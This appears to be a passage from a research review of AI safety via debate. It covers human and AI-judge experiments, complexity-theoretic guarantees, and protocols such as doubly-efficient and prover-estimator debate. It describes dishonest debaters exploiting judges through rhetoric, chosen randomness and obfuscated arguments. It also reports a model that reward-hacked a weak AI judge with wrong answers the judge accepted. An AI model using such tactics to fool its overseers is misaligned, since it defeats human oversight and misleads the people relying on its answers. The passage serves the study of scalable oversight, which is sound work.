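The experiments so far can test whether judges have the properties that the proofs assume, but none tests a complexity class, because a class describes how difficulty grows as questions get longer and each experiment used questions of roughly one size. Many of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, was one of several studies in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

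In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome false beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote 100 pairs of statements about them, each with one true and one false statement. In a pair about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it funded research and then lost interest.

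Participants first stated a general belief, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and chose one of the two statements. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The study included 507 people in five experiments. The table shows the percentage who chose the true statement in the main debate experiment and in consultancy.

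| Method | General belief at the start | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | true | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | false | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | true | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | false | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. In consultancy, people became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

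The judge in the theorem would choose the true statement every time, and these judges still fell far short of that. Their final score of 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing, since tossing a coin would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Most people who began with the false general belief still chose the false statement after the debate, as belief bias would predict.

The experiment also dropped the assumption that the facts debaters cite are genuine. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other said that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so they couldn't check these claims the way the judge could check a pixel in the cat-and-dog game. Even a modest improvement is encouraging under these conditions.

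Carro and colleagues also tested two of the remedies from 2018. They took majority votes in 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% if more confident judges got more weight. But voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share, and groups in which most members had started with the false general belief were right only 41.7% of the time, or 44.4% with weighting. Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the groups that talked.

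People's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Developers could use such ratings to set aside questions that people can't judge well, although about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

Rhetoric can mislead judges even when the facts are genuine. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The judges hadn't read the stories, but the researchers had instructed the AI debaters not to invent evidence. In 64 of the 68 debates, which covered four stories, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding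 jargon, using logical fallacies or changing the order of information. They did this equally often for the true and false accusations.

On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only the rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so the average probably overstates the effect of rhetoric in general. It may be a better estimate of the effect trained debaters would have, because they would also keep whatever worked.

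The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged. If Alice's new speech contained a fallacy, Bob had no chance to point it out, as a debater should. Liu and colleagues therefore show that human judges are open to manipulation, but not that debate fails to correct it, so the word "compromised" in their title is too strong.

### Experiments with model judges

Developers are likely to use AI judges for most debates because human time is expensive. In the Carro study, debates helped some AI judges and harmed others. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debates could add little. The researchers also instructed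 models to start from false beliefs, and some may have kept those beliefs only because they were following instructions.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers that a computer can check. One copy of a model proposed a solution, and a second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so the debaters had no secret information. The judge was sometimes much weaker than the debaters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

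The table compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The gain is in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves, according to a review of their written reasoning.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
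|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are significant, although the first was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic told it. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more.

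This tests whether judges carry out the procedure the theory assigns them. The judge in the proof always does the final check. The gpt-oss-20B judge often did its own check when there was no critic, but when there was one, it usually just summarised the critic's opinion, leaving the decision to one of the debaters.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference in the three successful pairs. Verdicts after the critic's first statement matched those after the full debate 94–99% of the time. This is consistent with the 2018 table, in which each added round moves debate up a level, because in theory this problem needs only two statements. A program is correct if it works for every input, so the critic only needs to name one input for which it fails, and the judge can work through that case. To see a benefit from longer debates, researchers would need problems on which the judge can't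 check the first objection.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when models train against a judge with systematic errors. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and didn't change during training. Each solution's reward was the average of eight verdicts from the judge, which evens out random errors but leaves systematic ones for the model to exploit.

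Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse, because it learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a second player criticised each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. With the critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

When the judge was weaker, models learned to exploit it sooner, but another round of debate made up for this. In this experiment, judge quality and the number of rounds could partly replace each other, which looks more like a gradual trade-off than a threshold.

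The improvement depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic's statements grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them in some such way. But the same limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

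## What do the results assume about optimal play?

Irving and colleagues proved that a debater who defends the right answer has a strategy that beats every opponent. They did not prove that debaters who play almost perfectly will be honest, or that training will produce such debaters. Their paper distinguishes these claims, but the phrase "debate with optimal play" makes them easy to confuse.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example of the difference between a winning strategy existing and real agents being able to learn it. Two debaters argue about a simulation with random steps, such as a weather forecast. A dishonest debater, Alice, could pick the random numbers so that every step looks plausible but the final result is wildly unlikely. The designer can prevent this by fixing the random numbers as part of the question. The simulation is then deterministic, so the theorem applies and an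 honest winning strategy exists. But Irving and colleagues think real agents probably couldn't learn that strategy, especially if the system is chaotic.

### One missed reply

Much can depend on one move, as a very small game shows. Alice says there are five primes below 8, but there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). As in the earlier prime-counting debates, she splits her count in each round and Bob disputes one half.

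| Round | Range | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob must dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 2 | 4–7 |
| 2 | 4–7 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 6–7 |
| 3 | 6–7 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 6 |

If Bob makes all three choices correctly, the judge checks 6 and Alice loses. If he instead picks 4–5 in the second round, Alice can tell the truth from then on, because her count for that range is true. The judge checks 4 or 5, finds that she is right, and wrongly rules that there are five primes below 8. The judge has followed the rule exactly and can't detect the mistake from the final check.

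A mistake can also cause an honest debater to lose. If Alice correctly says the total is four but miscounts one half, Bob can win, because the two counts have to add up to four and her count for the other half must therefore be wrong too.

Suppose that in every round, the debater who needs to find the right move misses it with probability ε, independently of the other rounds. Alice has to find the true counts while her current claim is true, and Bob has to find the false half while it is false. Each miss swaps who is winning. With no rounds left, a true claim wins and a false one loses, so the difference between their chances of winning is 1. Each earlier round multiplies that difference by 1 − 2ε, because the winning side stays the same with probability 1 − ε and switches with probability ε. Over n rounds, a true opening claim therefore wins with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ), and a false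 one with probability ½(1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ).

| Rounds | Honest opening wins if ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95.2% | 79.5% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 83.4% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 56.6% | 50.0% |

The honest debater keeps an advantage in this game, but the advantage shrinks quickly as debates get longer. With 100 rounds and a 1% miss rate, a debater defending a false count wins 43% of the time. The PSPACE proof needs the number of rounds to grow with the size of the question, so small errors matter most in the long debates that the method's theoretical power depends on.

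The table assumes that both debaters are equally good. If Alice misses 0.1% of the time and Bob 5%, she wins more than 97% of 100-round debates that she opens with a false count. To reduce this risk, Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both sides and letting each debater see the other's internal activations. Seeing the activations would make an intentional lie easy to discover but not necessarily easy to refute. Even with the same network on both sides, one debater may have a harder task. In prime counting, both need to know the true count for each half, but in other subjects it may be harder to find a flaw than to hide one.

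The order of play can also matter. In the experiment with handwritten digits, when the liar named its false digit in advance, the honest program won 90.4% of six-pixel debates if it moved second and 87.4% if it moved first. Developers can measure this difference and reduce it by having each pair debate twice, switching who moves first.

### Is almost optimal play honest?

Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters will try to be honest and will sometimes miss arguments without meaning to mislead, but they call this "far from a solid argument". They expect that someone could add randomness to the theoretical model and analyse approximate play, as the small calculation above does for one game. They also expect the result to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, especially how much credit a debater gets for a better argument compared with exposing a flaw.

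Scoring a debate only as a win or a loss could also encourage dishonesty. In Go, a player who is behind may start a risky fight, because losing by many points is no worse than losing by a few. A debater who is behind could likewise try a misleading argument that has a small chance of working. A score between −1 and 1 would remove the incentive for gambles that lower the debater's average result, but the judge would have to provide more information than who won.

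The digit experiment gives a little evidence about imperfect play. The programs chose each pixel by a random search through 10,000 possible continuations. The liar got credit for an image if any of the nine false digits worked, so random errors in the search tended to help the liar. When the researchers averaged three games for each false digit, the honest program's win rate rose from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four. Errors mattered only slightly in this experiment, but the games had at most six moves and the programs could query the judge without limit during the search.

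### Why honest debaters might forget how to refute lies

Even if the best debaters are honest, training might not produce such debaters or keep them honest. Irving and colleagues worry about this instability, which could become a cycle. Honest debaters stop encountering lies and forget how to refute them, so one debater can lie successfully until the other relearns the skill.

Under the usual definition, players are at an equilibrium when neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If Alice always gives the right answer and defends it perfectly, she wins every debate, so she can't improve. Bob loses whatever he does, so he can't improve either. They are therefore at an equilibrium even if Bob has no idea how to refute a lie. The equilibrium guarantees that Alice's answers are right, but Bob gets no reward for keeping the skill that made her honest.

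One remedy is to keep a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training, some of whom still lie. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did well without one. Irving and colleagues say a pool isn't guaranteed to prevent cycles and that they know of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at optimal play.

Two later papers prove a kind of convergence by treating debate as a game that the same players repeat many times. They are *Playing large games with oracles and AI debate* (2024), by Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen, Dean Foster and Elad Hazan, and *The hidden game problem* (2025), by Gon Buzaglo, Noah Golowich and Hazan. As Lechner and colleagues describe the setup, a fixed table gives the payoff for every pair of strategies, but it is too large to write out, so the debaters use an oracle to search it for good strategies. Both papers give efficient ways to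 play that do almost as well over time as the best fixed strategy. Standard results then imply that the players' average play approaches an equilibrium.

The players' average strategy can converge even while their individual strategies keep changing. For example, two people could cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever and still play each a third of the time. A guarantee about the average therefore doesn't show that the debater at the end of training is honest, although a developer could instead use a version chosen at random from the whole run. The guarantee also relies on an oracle for the hard task of finding good arguments. Above all, these papers assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. They address how to find an equilibrium of a given game, but not whether the game rewards the truth.

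### Could anyone build an optimal debater?

One commenter on Hubinger's first post, as mentioned earlier, objected that nobody could build the optimal models in his proofs. The full argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, methods such as debate, HCH and market making would solve problems outside P.
3. The existing arguments that these methods are safe are about models at equilibrium.

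The first two claims imply that nobody can build a machine that plays the equilibrium strategy. All three together imply that the existing safety arguments don't cover any machine that training could produce.

Someone drafting a summary of the post for the Alignment Newsletter, probably Rohin Shah, the newsletter's creator, replied that the complexity classes are only an analogy, in which P stands for whatever the human can do alone. Under this reading, the first premise becomes the claim that no machine can solve a problem the human can't, which is much harder to believe. The first commenter objected that Hubinger's proofs use P literally, since they have the human carry out polynomial-time procedures that no real person would. The summarizer answered that a literal reading has an absurd consequence, because if humans could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing else, no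 machine could solve a problem that humans can't.

The premises can't all be true, and the obvious one to reject is that humans can solve everything in P. The original argument doesn't use that premise, so this reply shows a problem with Hubinger's model of the human but doesn't defeat the objection.

Any real computer can handle only finitely many questions, so the first premise makes sense only as a claim about growth, namely that no machine can keep its running time polynomial on a problem outside P as the questions get longer. Lechner and colleagues support a version of this with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physical computer. They allow for quantum Turing machines, so the relevant class may be somewhat larger than P. They conclude that even a very advanced AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems,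 let alone PSPACE-hard ones.

At least for debate, the second premise depends on the unproved conjecture that P and PSPACE differ. It also concerns all possible questions, including the hardest and longest, whereas a laptop could perfectly play the prime-counting debate for numbers below 128. If the conjecture holds, the argument shows that nobody can build a debater that plays optimally on every PSPACE question, but optimal play may still be possible on the questions people actually ask.

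The third premise was fair in 2020, and the conclusion doesn't really need the other two. It only requires that trained models make mistakes, which the newsletter's author also expected. Training can leave a model short of optimal play even on easy problems. For example, Bob could lose the debate about primes below 8, although they are easy to count.

The first commenter asked whether it is bad news when a method reaches a very large complexity class, since its optimal models are then further from anything we can build. Hubinger thought it wasn't necessarily bad news, as long as developers find guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. This seems right, because a large class only describes the most the supervision would allow, and a developer can still use the method on easier questions.

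Lechner and colleagues argue that if physical limits prevent AI from having vastly more computing power than people in the relevant sense, its advantage will often come from what it has learned. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. When such a program seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. They therefore want a theory of debate to explain how the debaters learn.

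### Debaters who don't know the judge's rule

In the 2018 theorem, optimal debaters know exactly how the judge will respond to any transcript. Lechner and colleagues assume the debaters know only a list of possible judging rules, one of which the judge is using. Under each rule, the right answer to a question is the one Alice could defend against every reply from Bob.

The debaters then face a series of questions. For each one, Alice proposes yes or no, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict on the transcript. Nobody reveals the right answer, and the verdict can differ from it even when the judge follows the rule perfectly, because Alice may use a weak argument or Bob may miss a reply. Lechner and colleagues measure learning by how often Alice's proposed answer is wrong.

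In the smallest example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about the same question repeatedly. Alice can use argument A or B, and Bob then says yes or no. One of her arguments is decisive, meaning that the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge repeats Bob's answer. At first the debaters don't know the right answer or which argument is decisive. The results below are for the case where the answer is yes and the decisive argument is A.

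| Alice's answer | Her argument | If Bob says the opposite | If Bob says the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | A | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| yes | B | Alice loses | Alice wins |
| no | A | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| no | B | Alice loses | Alice wins |

Suppose Alice starts with a random combination, keeps it while it wins, and switches to an untried one when it loses. If Bob always says the opposite, she loses an average of 1.5 debates before she finds the only combination that works. If Bob always says the same as she does, she has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with "no" and argument B, and then she wins every debate with the wrong answer. The expected number of mistakes over T debates is therefore at least T/4.

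By the usual standard, Bob is optimal if he loses as few debates as possible in the worst case. The worst case is an Alice who already knows the right answer and the decisive argument. Every Bob loses every debate against her, so every Bob counts as optimal, including a useless one who always agrees. The cycle of forgetting arises in the same way.

Lechner and colleagues suggest judging Bob by his regret instead, which counts only the debates he lost but could have won after Alice's choices. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the two debaters' combined regret. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob could have won. Either he did win, which adds to Alice's regret, or he lost, which adds to his own. So if both debaters keep their regret low, few answers are wrong even when play isn't optimal, which is the kind of guarantee Hubinger wanted.

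### Rivals or partners?

Low worst-case regret isn't always possible, and when it isn't, the standard can be too lenient. In another example by Lechner and colleagues, the judge always announces the right answer to one special question, whatever the debaters say. The right answer to every other question is no, but Alice can defend it only by guessing a hidden bit, which may differ from question to question. If each round brings a new question of this kind, no strategy can lose fewer than half the debates on average.

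That makes T/2 the best worst-case regret for Alice. She can achieve this even if she guesses at random every time the special question comes up, ignoring the answer the judge announced the first time. If the question comes up in every round, she is wrong half the time on average, while two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

In their introduction, Lechner and colleagues describe learning in cases like this as "impossible" for adversarial debaters, but their example shows only that minimising worst-case regret permits a bad debater. It doesn't show that competition forces debaters to be bad, because an adversarial Alice who remembered the announced answer would have the same worst-case regret and would also make at most one mistake.

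The paper works out exactly how many mistakes cooperating debaters must expect in the worst case if their strategies involve no randomness. This number, the "debate learning dimension" d, is how many mistakes an opponent can force by choosing every question and verdict, as long as at least one rule on the list would have produced all the verdicts. The best strategy has to track how many mistakes the debaters would have made under each rule that is still possible, because they aren't told which of their past answers were wrong. The theorem ignores how much computing the debaters need, so a small d doesn't show that a neural network could learn the rule.

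Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperating debaters might be promising. Their partners share the goal of making few mistakes, but a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't reward that goal directly. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly and warned that the two might collude on lies that sound consistent. Cooperation works in the theorem because the theorem assumes the debaters have good intentions. The examples support rewarding debaters who explore the judge's rule more than they support ending the contest between them.

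### When a few verdicts are wrong

So far the judge has always followed one of the listed rules. Lechner and colleagues also consider what happens if up to k verdicts are corrupted, and illustrate the effect using a search for one key argument.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has twelve possible arguments. If the right answer is yes, one of them is the key, and the judge says yes whenever either debater uses it. Otherwise there is no key, and the judge always says no. Two cooperating debaters can try two arguments per round, so they can test all twelve in six rounds. If Alice alternates between yes and no during the search, she makes three mistakes whichever answer is right, and none afterwards.

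Suppose that an adversary changes the first ten yes verdicts to no. The debaters then have to use each argument in eleven rounds before ruling it out. The full search takes 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 rounds, and an Alice who alternates can make 33 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each guess, ten false answers add about ten mistakes plus smaller terms.

With 4d possible arguments, the same construction forces a number of mistakes proportional to dk, whatever strategy the debaters use. Lechner and colleagues slightly overstate the constant because they treat yes and no as equally likely after a long run of no verdicts, even though no is then more likely. Correcting this gives at least about dk/2 mistakes on average instead of dk, so the main result still holds. For example, if d is 50, ten corrupted verdicts in 1,000 rounds are enough to cause about 250 mistakes.

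The damage can't grow much faster than this, because Lechner and colleagues describe a strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average. The strategy runs 4k copies of the best learner and answers by majority vote. It passes each verdict to only one copy, chosen at random, so at most k copies can receive a false verdict and at least three-quarters of them receive none.

In the search for the key argument, the adversary sees the debaters' arguments before deciding which verdicts to corrupt. A judge who makes random mistakes would rarely misjudge the same argument ten times in a row, but a judge with a firm misconception about that argument could. Random corruption can also do disproportionate harm if it is frequent enough. In another of the paper's examples, the judge gives the right answer for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Debaters who choose their arguments at random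 and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If a third of the verdicts, chosen at random in advance, are always wrong, the chance of a right verdict falls to ⅔ × ¾ = ½. The verdicts then contain no information about the answer, and every strategy is wrong half the time on average.

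## Does the result survive when honest debaters have limited computing power?

The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and an honest debater may need a great deal of it. In the halving protocol, Alice has to state the snapshot of a computer halfway through a run of 2^m steps. In general, her quickest way to find it is to run the computation, which takes about 10³⁰ steps if m is 100. Counting primes is somewhat easier. With the method that Irving and colleagues cite, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about two weeks for 100-bit numbers, but about 40 trillion years for 200-bit numbers.

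If P and PSPACE differ, no debate protocol can let honest debaters play in polynomial time on every problem in PSPACE. Suppose an honest Alice and an honest Bob could both play in polynomial time on a given problem. A computer could then play them against each other and run the judge's algorithm to get the right answer, all in polynomial time, so the problem would be in P.

Limits on computing power matter because training can only teach a model strategies it can carry out. If defending the right answer takes 10³⁰ steps and inventing a plausible lie takes a thousand, the liar will win and training will reward lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the extreme case, a language model that could defend the truth only by searching through every possible solution. In slides on the same work, they say a better theory should allow for noisy human judgement, count exactly how many judgements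 a debate needs, keep honest play computationally feasible, and still let an honest debater beat a liar with unlimited computing power.

### When a liar can choose the noise

The 2018 protocol also fails if the process under debate is random. Suppose two debaters simulate 100 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice presents 100 heads as a typical result. Bob disputes this, and the halving protocol narrows their dispute to a single toss. The judge sees that a fair coin can come up heads and rules for Alice, although the chance of 100 heads is about 1 in 10³⁰. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem apply again, but real agents probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, for the reason given in the last section.

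Here Bob could win by pointing to the total number of heads. Irving and colleagues suggest looking for a quantity like this that drifts further than expected by chance, but they doubt that one always exists. Bob could instead present a second plausible outcome that would lead to a different decision, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a fair sample. They left the problem open in 2018.

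In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution called doubly-efficient debate, named for its limits on both the honest debater's work and the judge's. The debaters must carry out a task of T steps, some of which require human judgement, represented by an oracle. The debaters use their training to predict what a person would say, and they may lie about their predictions. The judge asks real people, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

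If people always give the same answer to the same question, the method from the earlier circuit example is enough. Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step by asking a person at most one question. Bob can find a wrong step by doing the task himself.

The table shows what each party must do, up to constant factors. S is the memory the task needs, l is the length of a question to a person, and K, explained below, measures how sensitive the task is to small errors.

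| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, repeated halving | T log T | S log T | 1 |
| Fixed answers, full written record | T log T | l log T | 1 |
| Random answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The first row shows the computation that the 2018 halving protocol requires. The protocol is feasible when T is polynomial, but T can be exponential for a problem in PSPACE.

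The protocol for random answers is the important new one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan tells the AI to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear flaws and combine the rest. People may disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so the answer depends on whom one happens to ask. For each such question, the debate goes as follows:

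1. Alice states the probability that a random person would say yes. Suppose she says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. The debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters, so neither can depend on the other. Suppose they are 0.62 and 0.71.
3. The two numbers add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the answer is yes and Alice leaves the study out.
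4. Bob either accepts this or stops the debate. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides who wins.

Alice can no longer choose the noise, because if Bob's number is random, the combined number is random too, whatever number she supplies. In the coin example, she could get 100 heads only by overstating the probability of heads, and Bob could then stop the debate and have that probability checked. Alice wins at least 60% of the time if her answer is right and she plays honestly, and at most 40% of the time if it is wrong and Bob plays honestly. Both limits hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes errors rarer.

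Many small errors in the probabilities could still add up. A task has sensitivity K if shifting the probability of every judgement by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. Suppose 1,000 people have answered a yes-or-no question. If the task is to pick one person at random and report their answer, K is 1. If the task is to determine whether the number of yes answers is odd, K can be about 1,000, because changing any one answer changes the result. If each answer then had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the result would be wrong about 43% of the time.

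The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million answers to settle one disputed probability, even when K is 1. The researchers also verified the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using different constants. A tighter proof could reduce the 20 million, but no protocol that works this way can avoid the factor K², since detecting an error of about 1/K in a probability takes about K² samples.

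The same protocols work when Alice first has to find a solution herself, such as her own plan for the caffeine question. If the human judge's answers are fixed, this covers NP with an oracle for human judgement. If they are random, it covers MA, which is like NP except that the polynomial-time checker may flip coins. The protocols need human time only during training. Afterwards, the debate still runs for each question, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

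Alice must write out every step of the argument in a form that people could check, even though the judge will look at only one. That is reasonable for a legal contract, but a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. If the model's own reasoning took 1,000 steps and the readable version took the cube of that number, Alice would have to write a billion steps.

### When neither debater can find the mistake

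In a recursive debate, the debaters expand only the part of an argument that they dispute, so they don't have to write everything out. This requires the honest debater to know which part is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could locate the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

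Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose Alice says that 8,633 is prime. If it were prime, dividing 2^8632 by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 7,020. A computer can check this quickly, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. However, the test doesn't reveal a factor.

Alice then argues that 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 47 and none from 48 to 92. Together, these claims would prove it is prime, because a number that isn't prime must have a factor between 2 and its square root, here just under 93. Bob knows that one of the claims is false but not which one. If he picks 2–47, everything Alice says from then on can be true, and she wins. He should have picked 48–92, because 89 is a factor. If he guesses in every round, he has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of leading the debate to 89.

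Bob could easily find 89 by trying every possible factor. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is too large for him to factor this way. A computer can quickly test whether it is prime, but nobody has published its factors.

"AI safety via debate" suggests that this factoring trick wouldn't defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But the paper also describes a general method that uses only logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that seems about 50% likely to both debaters, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), but neither debater knows which.

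She can then split each of these similarly. To defend a claim X, she picks another uncertain claim B and argues for "if B, then X" and "if the statement 'if B, then X' is true, then X is true". Both are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. After 20 rounds of splitting, her argument has about a million claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a one in a million chance of finding it.

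The judge can't reject all arguments like this, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can say that it must contain a mistake without saying where. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, a claim that the judge checks will almost certainly be true. When Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions, they already had more than 20 claims for each. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

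A commenter suggested that the debaters argue about whether an argument had been obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may suspect an argument because they have solved many similar problems. That experience can be a good reason for distrust even if the expert can't explain it to a judge without it.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate with cross-examination could settle problems in NEXP. After these experiments, they concluded that "if the debaters are in P then we can only trust conclusions in MA". MA is also the class that doubly-efficient debate reaches with random judgements. It leaves out arguments too long for the debaters to write down, which were the reason for using recursion.

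They think amplification has the same weakness. A person may break a question into subquestions that look sensible but that the model can't answer. Someone who looked at a few of the answers couldn't tell this from a good breakdown that leads to the right conclusion.

### Replacing the search for a flaw with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, keeps the recursion, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is instead of having to find the mistake. Alice then has to find fault with his probabilities. The original paper's main theorem contained an error, which came from defining a key condition in terms of conditional probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the corrected version.

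A debate with d levels goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small starting reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high or too low, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
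4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the claim above. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and Bob gains.
5. Alice picks the subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is furthest from the truth, and they return to step 2 for that subclaim.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

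The possible reward grows in each round, so an inconsistency that Alice exposes late in the debate outweighs anything she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This fits his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and a person judges whether the subclaim is true. Because she doesn't know which one is false either, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

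For every strategy Alice might use, the proof shows that there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't profitably dispute on average, and that he needs a limited multiple of her computing power. That multiple contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice uses very few subclaims at a time.

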